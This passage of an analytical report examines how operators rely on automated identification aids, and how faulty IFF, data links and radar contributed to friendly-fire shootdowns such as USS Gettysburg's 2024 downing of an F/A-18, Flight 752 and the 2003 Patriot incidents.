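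A single fault can degrade both a drone operator's video and the markers that identify friendly troops. A weak radio link, for example, may blur the video and delay the position reports used to place the markers. The operator then starts to depend on the markers just when they have become less accurate. In Kogler's experiment, the goggles and the aid were independent, so the soldiers never faced this combination.

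Dark goggles are only a rough substitute for bad drone video. They reduce contrast but leave the scene in continuous motion and in real time. Video can also lose resolution, lose frames or arrive late, and each of these removes different information. Some invented but plausible numbers show the difference:

- If each pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, a rifle one metre long is at most five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A viewer would struggle to tell it from a spade handle.
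- At one frame a second, a person running at five metres per second moves five metres between frames. Whatever that person did in between, such as dropping a weapon or picking up a child, does not appear.
- If the video arrives two seconds late, every frame can be sharp and the motion smooth, but the runner is already ten metres from where the screen shows him.

A viewer can see that an image is coarse or jerky and allow for it, but a constant delay is harder to notice because nothing in the picture looks wrong. These calculations show what information is missing, not how often people misidentify someone as a result. Kogler's experiment can't provide those error rates either, because he didn't vary resolution, frame rate or delay.

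### Uncertain evidence, decisions and confidence

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* argues that military decision aids lack an effective way to show uncertainty, and proposes a method for testing whether showing it helps people who use AI to recognise targets. Showing uncertainty is useful only if it improves people's decisions, so it does no good if they feel less sure but fire anyway.

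The Canadian programme has some evidence that decisions do change. In an experiment on display format, the researchers showed the aid's reliability as a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell. According to Bryant, this improved participants' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell enemies from friends. Showing reliability and identification in one display instead of separately also brought participants' use of the aid closer to the ideal. Bryant again reports no error rates, so the benefit could be large or small.

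A separate study by Bryant and Smith made the evidence about the targets uncertain. Participants played a foot soldier in a modified version of the computer game *Unreal Tournament* and had to shoot only enemies, whom they could tell from friends by uniforms, equipment, behaviour and an identification system. In some blocks of trials, a friend might have a feature that normally belonged to enemies. If the feature was conspicuous, participants shot more friends. When the uncertainty concerned the features of enemies instead, they hit fewer enemies but didn't shoot more friends. A fault's effect therefore depends on which side it misrepresents. A faulty feed is more dangerous for friends when it makes a friendly aircraft look like an attacker than when it obscures the features of enemies.

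Another experiment in the programme measured confidence directly. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin had 28 Canadian reservists patrol a simulated village in four blocks of twelve encounters. The researchers varied how many signs of hostility a figure showed and how noticeable they were. They also changed the briefing before each block so that participants only sometimes expected a threat.

Clearer signs made the reservists both more accurate and more confident. A threatening briefing made them more likely to report enemies but didn't significantly improve their success at finding real ones. It slightly increased the number of friends and neutral people they mistook for enemies, although the statistical evidence for this was marginal. Expecting an attack seems to have made the reservists accept weaker evidence of an enemy without improving their judgement.

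The strong signs in this experiment were true, so high confidence was usually justified. After a silent failure, a wrong track or label can look normal. If people base their confidence on how clear the evidence looks, they'll be just as confident in that track or label as in a correct one. This is an inference from the reservists' behaviour, since the researchers didn't show them clear but false signs.

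### How much of the decision belongs to the person

When a person approves what a machine proposes, it is often unclear how much the person contributed. Douer and Meyer measure this contribution with a formula from information theory:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action, such as firing or holding fire, and Y is the system's classification of the target. H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures in bits how hard the action is to predict. H(X|Y) is the same measure for someone who already knows the classification. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is the share of the uncertainty about the action that the classification doesn't explain.

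For an invented example, suppose a system labels half of all targets hostile, and a controller follows the label nine times out of ten, whichever label it is. The controller fires half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits

Responsibility is scored from zero, for a controller who always follows the label, to 100%, for one whose actions have no connection with the label. The controller's responsibility is 47%, and it falls to 8% if the controller follows 99 labels in 100.

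Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. Even in that sense, the score must be interpreted carefully, because it measures how far a person's decisions differ from the machine's, not how much thought went into them. A controller who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 100%, while one who examines every target thoroughly and finds that the system is always right scores zero, the same as one who approves everything without looking.

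Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students had to decide whether a rectangle on the screen was a short, intact item or a long, defective one. The two kinds overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Correct answers earned a point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two.

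The researchers varied how hard the task was for the person and how accurate the system was. An accurate classifier, human or machine, would be right about 87% of the time without help, and a less accurate one about 69%. Each student did 100 trials with each system, and the researchers scored the last 50. They compared the students' actual responsibility with that of an ideal user, who would combine both sources optimally.

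| Student | System | Ideal responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students rightly gave more weight to the better system, but often not enough. The problem was worst among less accurate students with an accurate system, who overrated their own judgement compared with the machine's and did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Their relying too little on a good system is the opposite of the automation bias in Dzindolet's study, where students relied too much on a poor aid. Both results are consistent with people adjusting too little to the quality of their equipment, though the tasks were so different that the comparison is loose.

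The students judged their own contribution fairly well. On a scale from 1 to 7, the less accurate students rated it at 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. The ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had departed from its advice.

Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person contributes meaningfully. If a machine is much better than its supervisor at the task, the supervisor should mostly agree with it, and so adds little. This argument is sound when the machine works and the person has some independent information, as the students did when they looked at the rectangle themselves. A controller whose radar track and "hostile" label both come from the same misaligned radar has no independent information, and so can't correct the machine or usefully confirm its output.

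### Newer AI aids

The experiments described so far used simulated aids that give one of two answers. Recent work has moved to AI that recommends actions or explains itself, but much of it does not study the decision to fire. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) addresses the control of combat drones in complex missions. Trust is worth measuring, but it isn't the same as behaviour. In the second Canadian experiment on rifle aids, changing how soldiers activated the aid and how it gave its answer affected their trust in it but generally not their use of it.

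Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested a language model that answers questions from a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. Four of the air force's image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test with the manual at hand and averaged 26.5 minutes. The AI system finished in 7.1 minutes and matched their score of eight out of ten.

None of the analysts used the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes. Matching scores don't show this either, because it depends on which questions each got wrong. An analyst who misses the same two questions as the AI will approve both of its errors, while one who misses a different two will disagree with it on four questions and have a chance to recheck each. The test also covered antennas and radio waves, not recognizing targets in photographs. Dantas and colleagues call the work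 a pilot and plan to later compare analysts doing the task with and without the system.

### Faults that nobody announces

Kogler's soldiers knew that two of their five friends would come up as "unknown", a warning that a controller facing a silent failure doesn't get. The participants in the first Canadian experiment who received no reliability figure were closer to the controller's position, as were the students in Tel Aviv, who knew only that the two systems might differ in accuracy. But each system's error rate stayed constant, and the students found out after every trial whether they had been right. Controllers may wait days to learn what they shot at, or never learn it.

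Real faults are also less random than those in most experiments. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied sixty command teams with imperfect software agents. They point out that many automation failures are systematic. Dead IFF equipment is an example.

A better test would let an aid work well until people had grown used to it, then break it without telling them. Published experiments of that kind with weapon controllers are hard to find, and none of Kogler, Bryant, or Douer and Meyer describes one. However, Douer and Meyer's model can be used to calculate what would happen in their factory task if the accurate system stuck on red, marking every item defective, and a less accurate student went on using it as before. In this comparison, rejecting an intact item corresponds to shooting a friend.

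| How the student uses the system | Intact items wrongly rejected, system working | Intact items wrongly rejected, system stuck on red |
|---|---|---|
| Ideally, for a system that works | 12% | 93% |
| As the average less accurate student did | 14% | 69% |
| Ignores it | 31% | 31% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the middle row assumes that the average student adjusted equally to red and green lights. While the system works, the ideal user does best and the student who ignores the light does worst. Once the light sticks, the order reverses. The average student's excessive self-confidence, which made results only about two percentage points worse when the system was working, now prevents roughly a quarter of the wrongful rejections. Whether someone trusts a machine too little therefore depends on how likely it is to fail without warning.

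The students would probably have noticed a stuck light. The working system showed red on about 43% of trials, so ten reds in a row would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 10,000 runs of ten trials. But a controller watching one unidentified aircraft may have to decide after seeing a single label.

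## The 2024 shootdown of a US Navy jet by USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles over the Red Sea at two aircraft that its displays had labelled "unknown". The captain and his watch team took them for cruise missiles. Both were US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

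In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation report with many passages redacted. Air Force Times gives a detailed chronology based on it, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes much of what investigators recorded about the equipment.

### How the night unfolded

Gettysburg directed air defence for Truman's strike group, which consisted of the carrier and its escort ships and aircraft. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for more than a year, but the cruiser and the carrier had little practice fighting together. According to TWZ, Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day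 group exercise to two days. Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. The watch team in its combat information centre, the room where the crew operates the ship's sensors and weapons, didn't understand when the jets would leave and return.

The times below follow Air Force Times, which appears to use Zulu time (UTC) throughout. Yemen is three hours ahead.

| Time | Event |
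|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Link 16 works poorly and drops out regularly. IFF fails intermittently, and the strike group does little about it. |
| 18 December | Gettysburg arrives in the Red Sea, four days after Truman. |
| 21 December, about 5 p.m. | The group launches strikes on Houthi targets. |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down. |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders switch some strike jets to air defence. |
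| Before 11:25 p.m. | As jets return, Gettysburg's watch team changes over and a helicopter lands on the cruiser, which reduces its radar coverage. Its IFF malfunctions, and so does the radar on the group's E-2D warning aircraft. People on Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have landed. |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires two missiles. It also targets a third friendly jet but doesn't fire. |
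| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain, who supervises the fighting for the strike group's admiral, gives no order to stop. |

The strike group's staff got its first warning at 11:25, when its military lawyer noticed blue (friendly) tracks on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." So at least one display in the group showed the contact as friendly at about the time Gettysburg was firing.

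For most of the five minutes without an order, it was too late to help the second jet. The cruiser launched the missile at it within about a minute of the first, so anyone on the carrier who wanted to prevent that launch had about a minute to notice the mistake and reach the cruiser. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation nevertheless found the admiral should have stopped the second shot. An order might have helped even after launch, because in US air-defence usage "hold fire" tells the crew to stop missiles already in flight from reaching the target if they can, while "cease fire" lets them continue. For the rest of the five minutes, only the third jet was still at risk. TWZ also reports that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

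### Stale replies and failed matches

Several members of Gettysburg's crew told investigators that IFF failed often and in different ways. The report, as quoted by TWZ, lists problems including "stale IFF video", missing Mode 5 video, and IFF "not correlating with CEC".

"Video" here means the marks that IFF replies make on a radar display, not camera footage. Each mark appears at the distance and bearing from which a reply came. When this video is stale, the screen still shows marks from earlier replies after the jet has moved on. If replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF, don't appear, a jet that replied correctly looks the same on the screen as one that did not reply.

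Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. To label a track as a friend from an IFF reply, the software must establish that both belong to the same aircraft, largely by comparing their positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jet flies at 150 metres per second and the software accepts a match within one kilometre. The position from a seven-second-old reply is 1,050 metres behind the jet, so the match fails. The screen may then show the friendly reply and the track about a kilometre apart, with the track still labelled "unknown". Fresh replies can also fail to match if the two systems' clocks or north references differ.

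An old mark could also cause the opposite mistake, in which the crew holds fire on a real missile because it flew past the mark and picked up the friendly label. TWZ's quotations describe faults that recurred during the deployment but don't tie any of them to the labels at 11:25. Either a failed match or replies that never reached the display would explain those labels well.

Many people on the ship knew that IFF was unreliable, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators did not know it was malfunctioning that night. In terms of the earlier IFF calculation, they in effect assumed that the chance of their equipment being dead was about zero, when weeks of failures justified a much higher figure. Challenging an aircraft they knew to be friendly might have revealed the problem, although equipment with an intermittent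 fault can pass a single test.

### The other sources of information

Link 16 should have provided a separate check. Each aircraft on the network regularly transmits its own position and identity in a message called PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification), so the receiving ship doesn't need to detect the aircraft by radar or challenge it.

The three-hour outage can't by itself explain why this check failed, because the link came back more than two hours before the shots. It may have left the watch team with a poor idea of which jets were airborne. But the report also lists a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among the ship's deficiencies at the time of the decision. An outage that stops every track from the link is easy to notice, but if only one jet's messages are missing, the display looks normal and doesn't show that jet as friendly. Although the crew had seen Link 16 fail repeatedly,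 investigators found that a false belief that it and IFF were working contributed to the error.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same combat system, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He says the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16, and also that PPLI messages were getting stuck in the ship's software. Only the second is a fault in the cruiser, but both would look the same on Gettysburg's screen, so if the report that the jet "wasn't transmitting" came from the cruiser, it is weak evidence of a fault in the jet.

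The gap in radar coverage was deliberate. Eyer explains that a cruiser shuts down much of its radar when a helicopter takes off or lands, to avoid harming the aircraft. The people who arranged the landing knew this, but a symbol that disappears for that reason looks much like one that disappears because a jet has landed. TWZ reports that full coverage returned only shortly before the cruiser fired. According to Eyer, an operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it a "Vampire", the codeword for an incoming anti-ship missile. If he is right, the crew lost the earlier identification along with the track, and the returning jet appeared as a new contact close to the ships.

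An E-2D Hawkeye, a propeller aircraft with a large radar, was overhead and could have helped fill the gap, but its radar was also having problems. TWZ and The Aviationist don't report how those problems affected the picture of the airspace or whether Gettysburg's crew knew about them. An unbroken radar track from the E-2D could have shown where the jet had come from, though it would not have proved the jet's identity.

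Truman's crew knew the jets were still in the air because they were bringing them in to land. But Air Force Times reports that some messages went unacknowledged during the return and that observers on Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft was already aboard. This belief probably contributed as much to the shootdown as any sensor fault. An "unknown" track near a carrier that is recovering aircraft is most likely a late arrival, but it looks like an attack to a crew that thinks the last jet has landed. One radio call to the carrier could have corrected the belief without any repairs.

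The watch team could have seen the missing IFF reply, the missing PPLI message and the track's sudden appearance as three separate signs of an enemy. Eyer argues that the first two had the same cause. He says IFF and PPLI messages, along with reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators, were getting stuck in the command-and-decision program of Aegis, the combat system that connects the ship's radar, displays and missiles. If so, the second missing message added very little evidence that the track was an enemy.

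Eyer also describes a safeguard that this fault could defeat. Before a missile launch, the system automatically sends an IFF challenge and blocks the launch if the target returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If the same software held up replies to both the display and the safeguard, the jet would look unidentified to the crew and the safeguard wouldn't stop the launch. The quotations from the Navy's report record failures in displaying and matching IFF replies, but they don't confirm this mechanism.

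### Crew or equipment

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary mentions no equipment fault. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article describes the IFF malfunction and the trouble with the E-2D's radar. Perhaps "mechanical" was meant to exclude software and electronics; if not, the statement conflicts with the investigation.

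Other evidence suggests that equipment problems contributed to the shootdown. Business Insider, in an account republished by Ubirata Online, reports that early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system Gettysburg used to work with other units, which affected identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. The American Homefront Project (2025) reports, however, that the cruiser had the latest version of the Aegis software.

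A Navy officer who briefed reporters said that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". TWZ also quotes a senior officer who said that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, slightly less than the roughly $60 million that Business Insider gives as the price of the lost jet. The spending covers Aegis deficiencies generally, so it doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to IFF. The first officer said that the Navy had worked to get the software fixed but was still working through a wider backlog of Aegis defects.

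The widespread fault also supports the Navy's emphasis on people. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and officials said that the IFF problem extended well beyond Gettysburg. Yet none of the other ships is known to have shot down an American jet, so something about this ship or this night must also have mattered. The obvious candidates are the cruiser's short time with the group, the change of watch and the belief that everyone had landed. Business Insider and Task & Purpose also mention possible fatigue and other physical or psychological strains, after the group had spent hours that night defending itself.

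The two explanations are compatible. If the IFF replies had reached the right tracks, the jets would have appeared as friends and, on Eyer's account, the missile system would have blocked the launch. If the outgoing watch had told the incoming one that IFF was failing, or if someone had insisted on checking with the carrier, the crew might have held fire despite the fault. The public summary therefore misleads by omission, even though everything it lists may have contributed. A reader of that summary alone would conclude that other ships needed better-drilled crews, and would have no reason to think that their software needed repair.

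The Navy's own response covered both. Besides the work on Aegis, it started 15 training initiatives.

The main points of Eyer's account have held up fairly well. He blamed faulty messages in Aegis months before officials publicly discussed software defects, and the report's references to IFF and PPLI are consistent with his account. Other parts still depend on his unnamed sources, such as his claim that the Navy rushed the program's delivery and didn't tell the ship about its faults. He also says that CEC was down that night and that the ship never reported it. The report lists poor matching with CEC among the IFF failures, which implies that CEC was working at least some of the time. Elsewhere, TWZ prints "CDEC" among the deficient systems, which may be a misprint for CEC but could refer to something else.

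### Why investigators faulted the captain

A captain has a strong excuse for firing when the screen shows an unidentified object approaching during a missile attack. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* notes that air-defence crews in the Red Sea may have only seconds to decide. Eyer says the group was under "Air Warning Red", meaning an attack was in progress, and that its ships had orders to destroy anything they couldn't positively identify as friendly. Such an order makes a missing IFF reply a reason to shoot.

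Investigators accepted some of this. They found that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him, and that he had low situational awareness and his team couldn't help him regain it. They still judged the decision wrong given the "totality of information" available to him, which included far more than the label on the track.

Air Force Times reports that the captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised when commanders switched strike jets to air defence, and that he called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore had reason to expect friendly aircraft that weren't in the original plan. The crew had weeks of experience with failing IFF and Link 16. According to The Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigators also concluded that the captain could have understood and mitigated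 both the equipment's condition and his team's lack of proficiency. On this view, his mistake began well before 11:25, with his failure to find out how far he could trust his displays.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigation also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. Whether this was automation bias depends on what other evidence they had. Eyer describes three pieces. The first was the valid IFF reply before the helicopter landed. The second was an operator's report, sent by pressing a button, that he recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but the software delayed it. The third was a statement over the air-defence radio by a woman on the carrier that the jet was friendly, but she didn't say it forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

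If Eyer is right, people had correctly identified the jet three times before the missile hit it. But a reply that only one operator saw, or a report stuck in a computer, was not "available" to the captain in the ordinary sense, because he could have learned of it only by asking or being told. The investigators' judgement is convincing if a captain who knows his systems are unreliable is expected to ask such questions, but harsh if he had only the final seconds to ask them. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. That seems right for the hours before the shots, when someone could have passed on the IFF fault or counted the jets still in the air. It is less persuasive for the last minute. None of these press accounts gives the height and speed that Gettysburg's display showed for the jets, which would help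 show how much they looked like missiles.

The accounts also differ on one word of the main finding. In the versions quoted by Breaking Defense, Task & Purpose and The Washington Times, the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", while TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The rest of the sentence matches closely, so one version is probably a transcription error, more likely TWZ's because the other three outlets agree. The criticism differs slightly, since an unreasonable decision is one that a competent captain would not have made on the same information, while "irresponsible" suggests carelessness. Both versions also describe the shootdown as preventable, and the fuller quotations add "by action at multiple levels".

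Vice Admiral George Wikoff commanded US naval forces in the Middle East at the time of the shootdown. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews.

### What the Navy withheld

The shootdown report was the most heavily redacted of the four investigation reports the Navy released together, according to Breaking Defense. The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments, and Air Force Times reports that many of the conclusions are missing too. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

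It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed the captain. Air Force Times and TWZ write that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, which can mean either dismissal or an ordinary handover. The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't state whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer says that the Navy didn't fire him but that his career was over.

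The public also learned late how close the cruiser had come to destroying more aircraft. The military's first statement mentioned one jet. The Maritime Executive soon relayed a source's account of a second, but a third emerged only with the investigation. Air Force Times reports that a third party had already posted on social media some of what the airmen had told squadron mates. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another such incident.

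## Other investigations of air-defence errors

IFF, the data link, the radar coverage and the crew's understanding of who was airborne all failed on Gettysburg on the same night, so it is hard to tell how much each failure mattered. This is easier to judge in other investigations because the information failed at different points. In Iran, a missile launcher's recorded heading was wrong. In Kuwait, a British jet's transponder stopped working without any warning in the cockpit. On USS Vincennes, the crew misreported correct information from the ship's computer.

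### Flight 752 and a launcher that had lost north

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport at 6:12 a.m. on 8 January 2020 with 176 people on board. Four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and it expected a counter-attack. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had moved missile launchers close to the airport. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1 vehicle with its own radars, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing everyone on board.

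For three days, Iran denied shooting down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and then it blamed human error. Its accident investigators concluded that the air-defence crew had failed to realign the launcher after moving it. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had a team of officials test that account against public evidence and classified intelligence, and published the results in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

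A radar on a vehicle measures direction relative to the vehicle, and the system adds the vehicle's stored heading to get a compass direction. If that heading is wrong, the whole picture rotates around the launcher by the size of the error.

According to Janes (2020), a defence publisher, Iran's report of July 2020 gave the error as 107° (the final report has 105°) and the airliner's false direction as 52°, or roughly north-east. Subtracting 107° from 52° gives −55°, which is the same as 305°, so the airliner was really heading roughly north-west. It was climbing away from the airport, which lay to the south-east, but seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

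The one-degree misalignment described earlier moved an aircraft 700 metres on the screen. For large angles, the displacement is:

displacement = 2 × distance × sin(angle / 2)

With an error of 105°, an aircraft 12 km away appears 19 km from its true position.

According to Iran, the operator classified the airliner as a threat at 06:13:56 and, at 06:14:19, sent a message to the coordination centre that had to approve any shot. He heard nothing and fired twenty seconds later. The centre's recordings contain no such message, and the Canadian team couldn't confirm that he ever sent it. If he did, he had no way to tell whether a superior was still deciding or had never received it. The procedure Iran describes required him to hold fire if he got no reply. But the launcher evidently could fire without approval, so a superior's control over the shot depended on the operator following that procedure.

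A Revolutionary Guard general said the operator had ten seconds to decide, although Iran's own timings show 43 seconds between the classification and the first missile. The general also suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had cut the operator off. The Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. It added that overload should also have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported that it did.

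The Canadian team accepted the core of Iran's account. It thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, found no sign that anyone had planned the shootdown, and knew of nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without permission. It disputed much of the rest:

- Iran says the error arose when the launcher moved 100 metres at 04:54. Missile experts told the team that a Tor driving such a short distance under its own power doesn't normally need realigning. A longer trip on a trailer with the power off could have caused the error, but the team couldn't show that this had happened.
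- Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. The team found this hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert.
- Iran's report concentrates on one operator. A Tor normally has a crew of three or four, and a command post above it should have noticed aircraft appearing from the wrong side of the city.

The dispute about standby matters because four other airliners left the airport between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on, the crew probably saw them coming from the wrong direction, and their superiors had four chances to find the fault. If it was off, the crew had been watching for less than eight minutes when they fired. The military had other data to compare with the crew's radar. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that the military had been sent the airliner's flight plan and that a joint civil-military centre was receiving civil radar data. Nobody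 outside Iran knows whether any of this information reached the launcher.

The launcher also had its own checks. Misalignment doesn't affect measured height, so a careful operator might have noticed that the target he took for a cruise missile was climbing, although the Canadian team didn't know how precisely this Tor displayed height. Some Tors have a camera that might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. An IFF challenge might have been useless, because Russian military equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders.

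Canada's team had no access to the launcher's recorders, the witnesses or the wreckage, and Canada was seeking reparations from Iran. The team's criticism is strongest where it shows that Iran's statements are inconsistent. Its conclusion that the command post "very likely" missed several opportunities is weaker, because it depends on the operator having reported the earlier flights as the procedure required.

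### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system killed three airmen in two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The system had located the aircraft correctly but classified them as missiles, whereas the launcher that shot down Flight 752 had the aircraft's position wrong.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was beginning its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq was not known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and the system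 received no reply to its IFF challenge. They had about a minute to respond, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men on board the Tornado.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the crew didn't know about, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

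The Patriot battery's equipment for sending encrypted challenges was working. The check suggested earlier for a doubtful IFF set, challenging an aircraft already known to be friendly, would therefore have succeeded and made the crew more confident that the silent contact was an enemy. That check tests only the equipment that sends the challenge, so someone also has to challenge each aircraft after take-off to test whether it replies. A senior RAF commander recommended doing this and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

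The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. It's unclear how much the codes would have helped, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The crew's isolation made these problems worse. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with a wider view of the airspace they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Waiting to fire might also have prevented the error, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

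Less is public about the second shootdown. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's (2007) *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army fitted the system to its operators.

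The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three general weaknesses. The encrypted IFF then in use performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained crews to trust largely automatic software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack, but in the war nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas and coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

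Hawley writes that tests had shown years before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never included this information and rewarded fast routines and "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had weakened.

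Hawley calls the result automation bias. The term suits the training he describes, but it suits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less well, because automation bias means underrating other evidence. The crew had a missile symbol, a failed IFF challenge and almost no outside information, and their alternative was to wait while an apparent missile flew at them. They might have doubted the missile label if someone had told them how broad its definition was.

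In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Nobody was hurt, according to a US Army statement of December 2004.

### Flight 17 and a launcher on its own

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. The images they gathered show the launcher travelling without the other vehicles of a Buk unit.

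A full Buk unit includes a search radar that scans in all directions at long range, a command vehicle that combines the data and assigns targets, and several launchers. Each launcher has its own radar and can find, track and hit a target on its own. But that radar covers only a sector in front of the vehicle and is designed mainly to guide a missile to a target that someone else has chosen.

The crew of a lone launcher can see a target's distance, direction, height and speed on their screen. Airliners can't answer a military IFF challenge, so an airliner and an enemy bomber look alike to them. The search radar can't identify an airliner either, but it would show the other aircraft nearby, and about 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine that day. Several large aircraft following each other along the same line at the same height look like traffic on an airway.

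Flight 17 was flying level at about 33,000 feet and 900 km/h, which fits a large military transport jet as well as an airliner. An Antonov An-26, a small propeller transport, had been shot down nearby three days earlier, but An-26s can't fly that high. A crew expecting another one could have ruled it out from the height alone.

It has not been established whether the crew that shot down Flight MH17 were expecting a military aircraft. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022 and thought it plausible that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft, but it didn't determine who gave the order to fire or why. The crew may have misjudged a bare symbol, ignored a displayed height, or fired because someone had told them by telephone what was coming. The missing search radar is a good explanation of how such a mistake could happen, but no investigation has shown that it caused this one.

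### Flight 655: right data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Unlike the Buk crew, they had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. It had tracked the airliner from soon after take-off and recorded it correctly.

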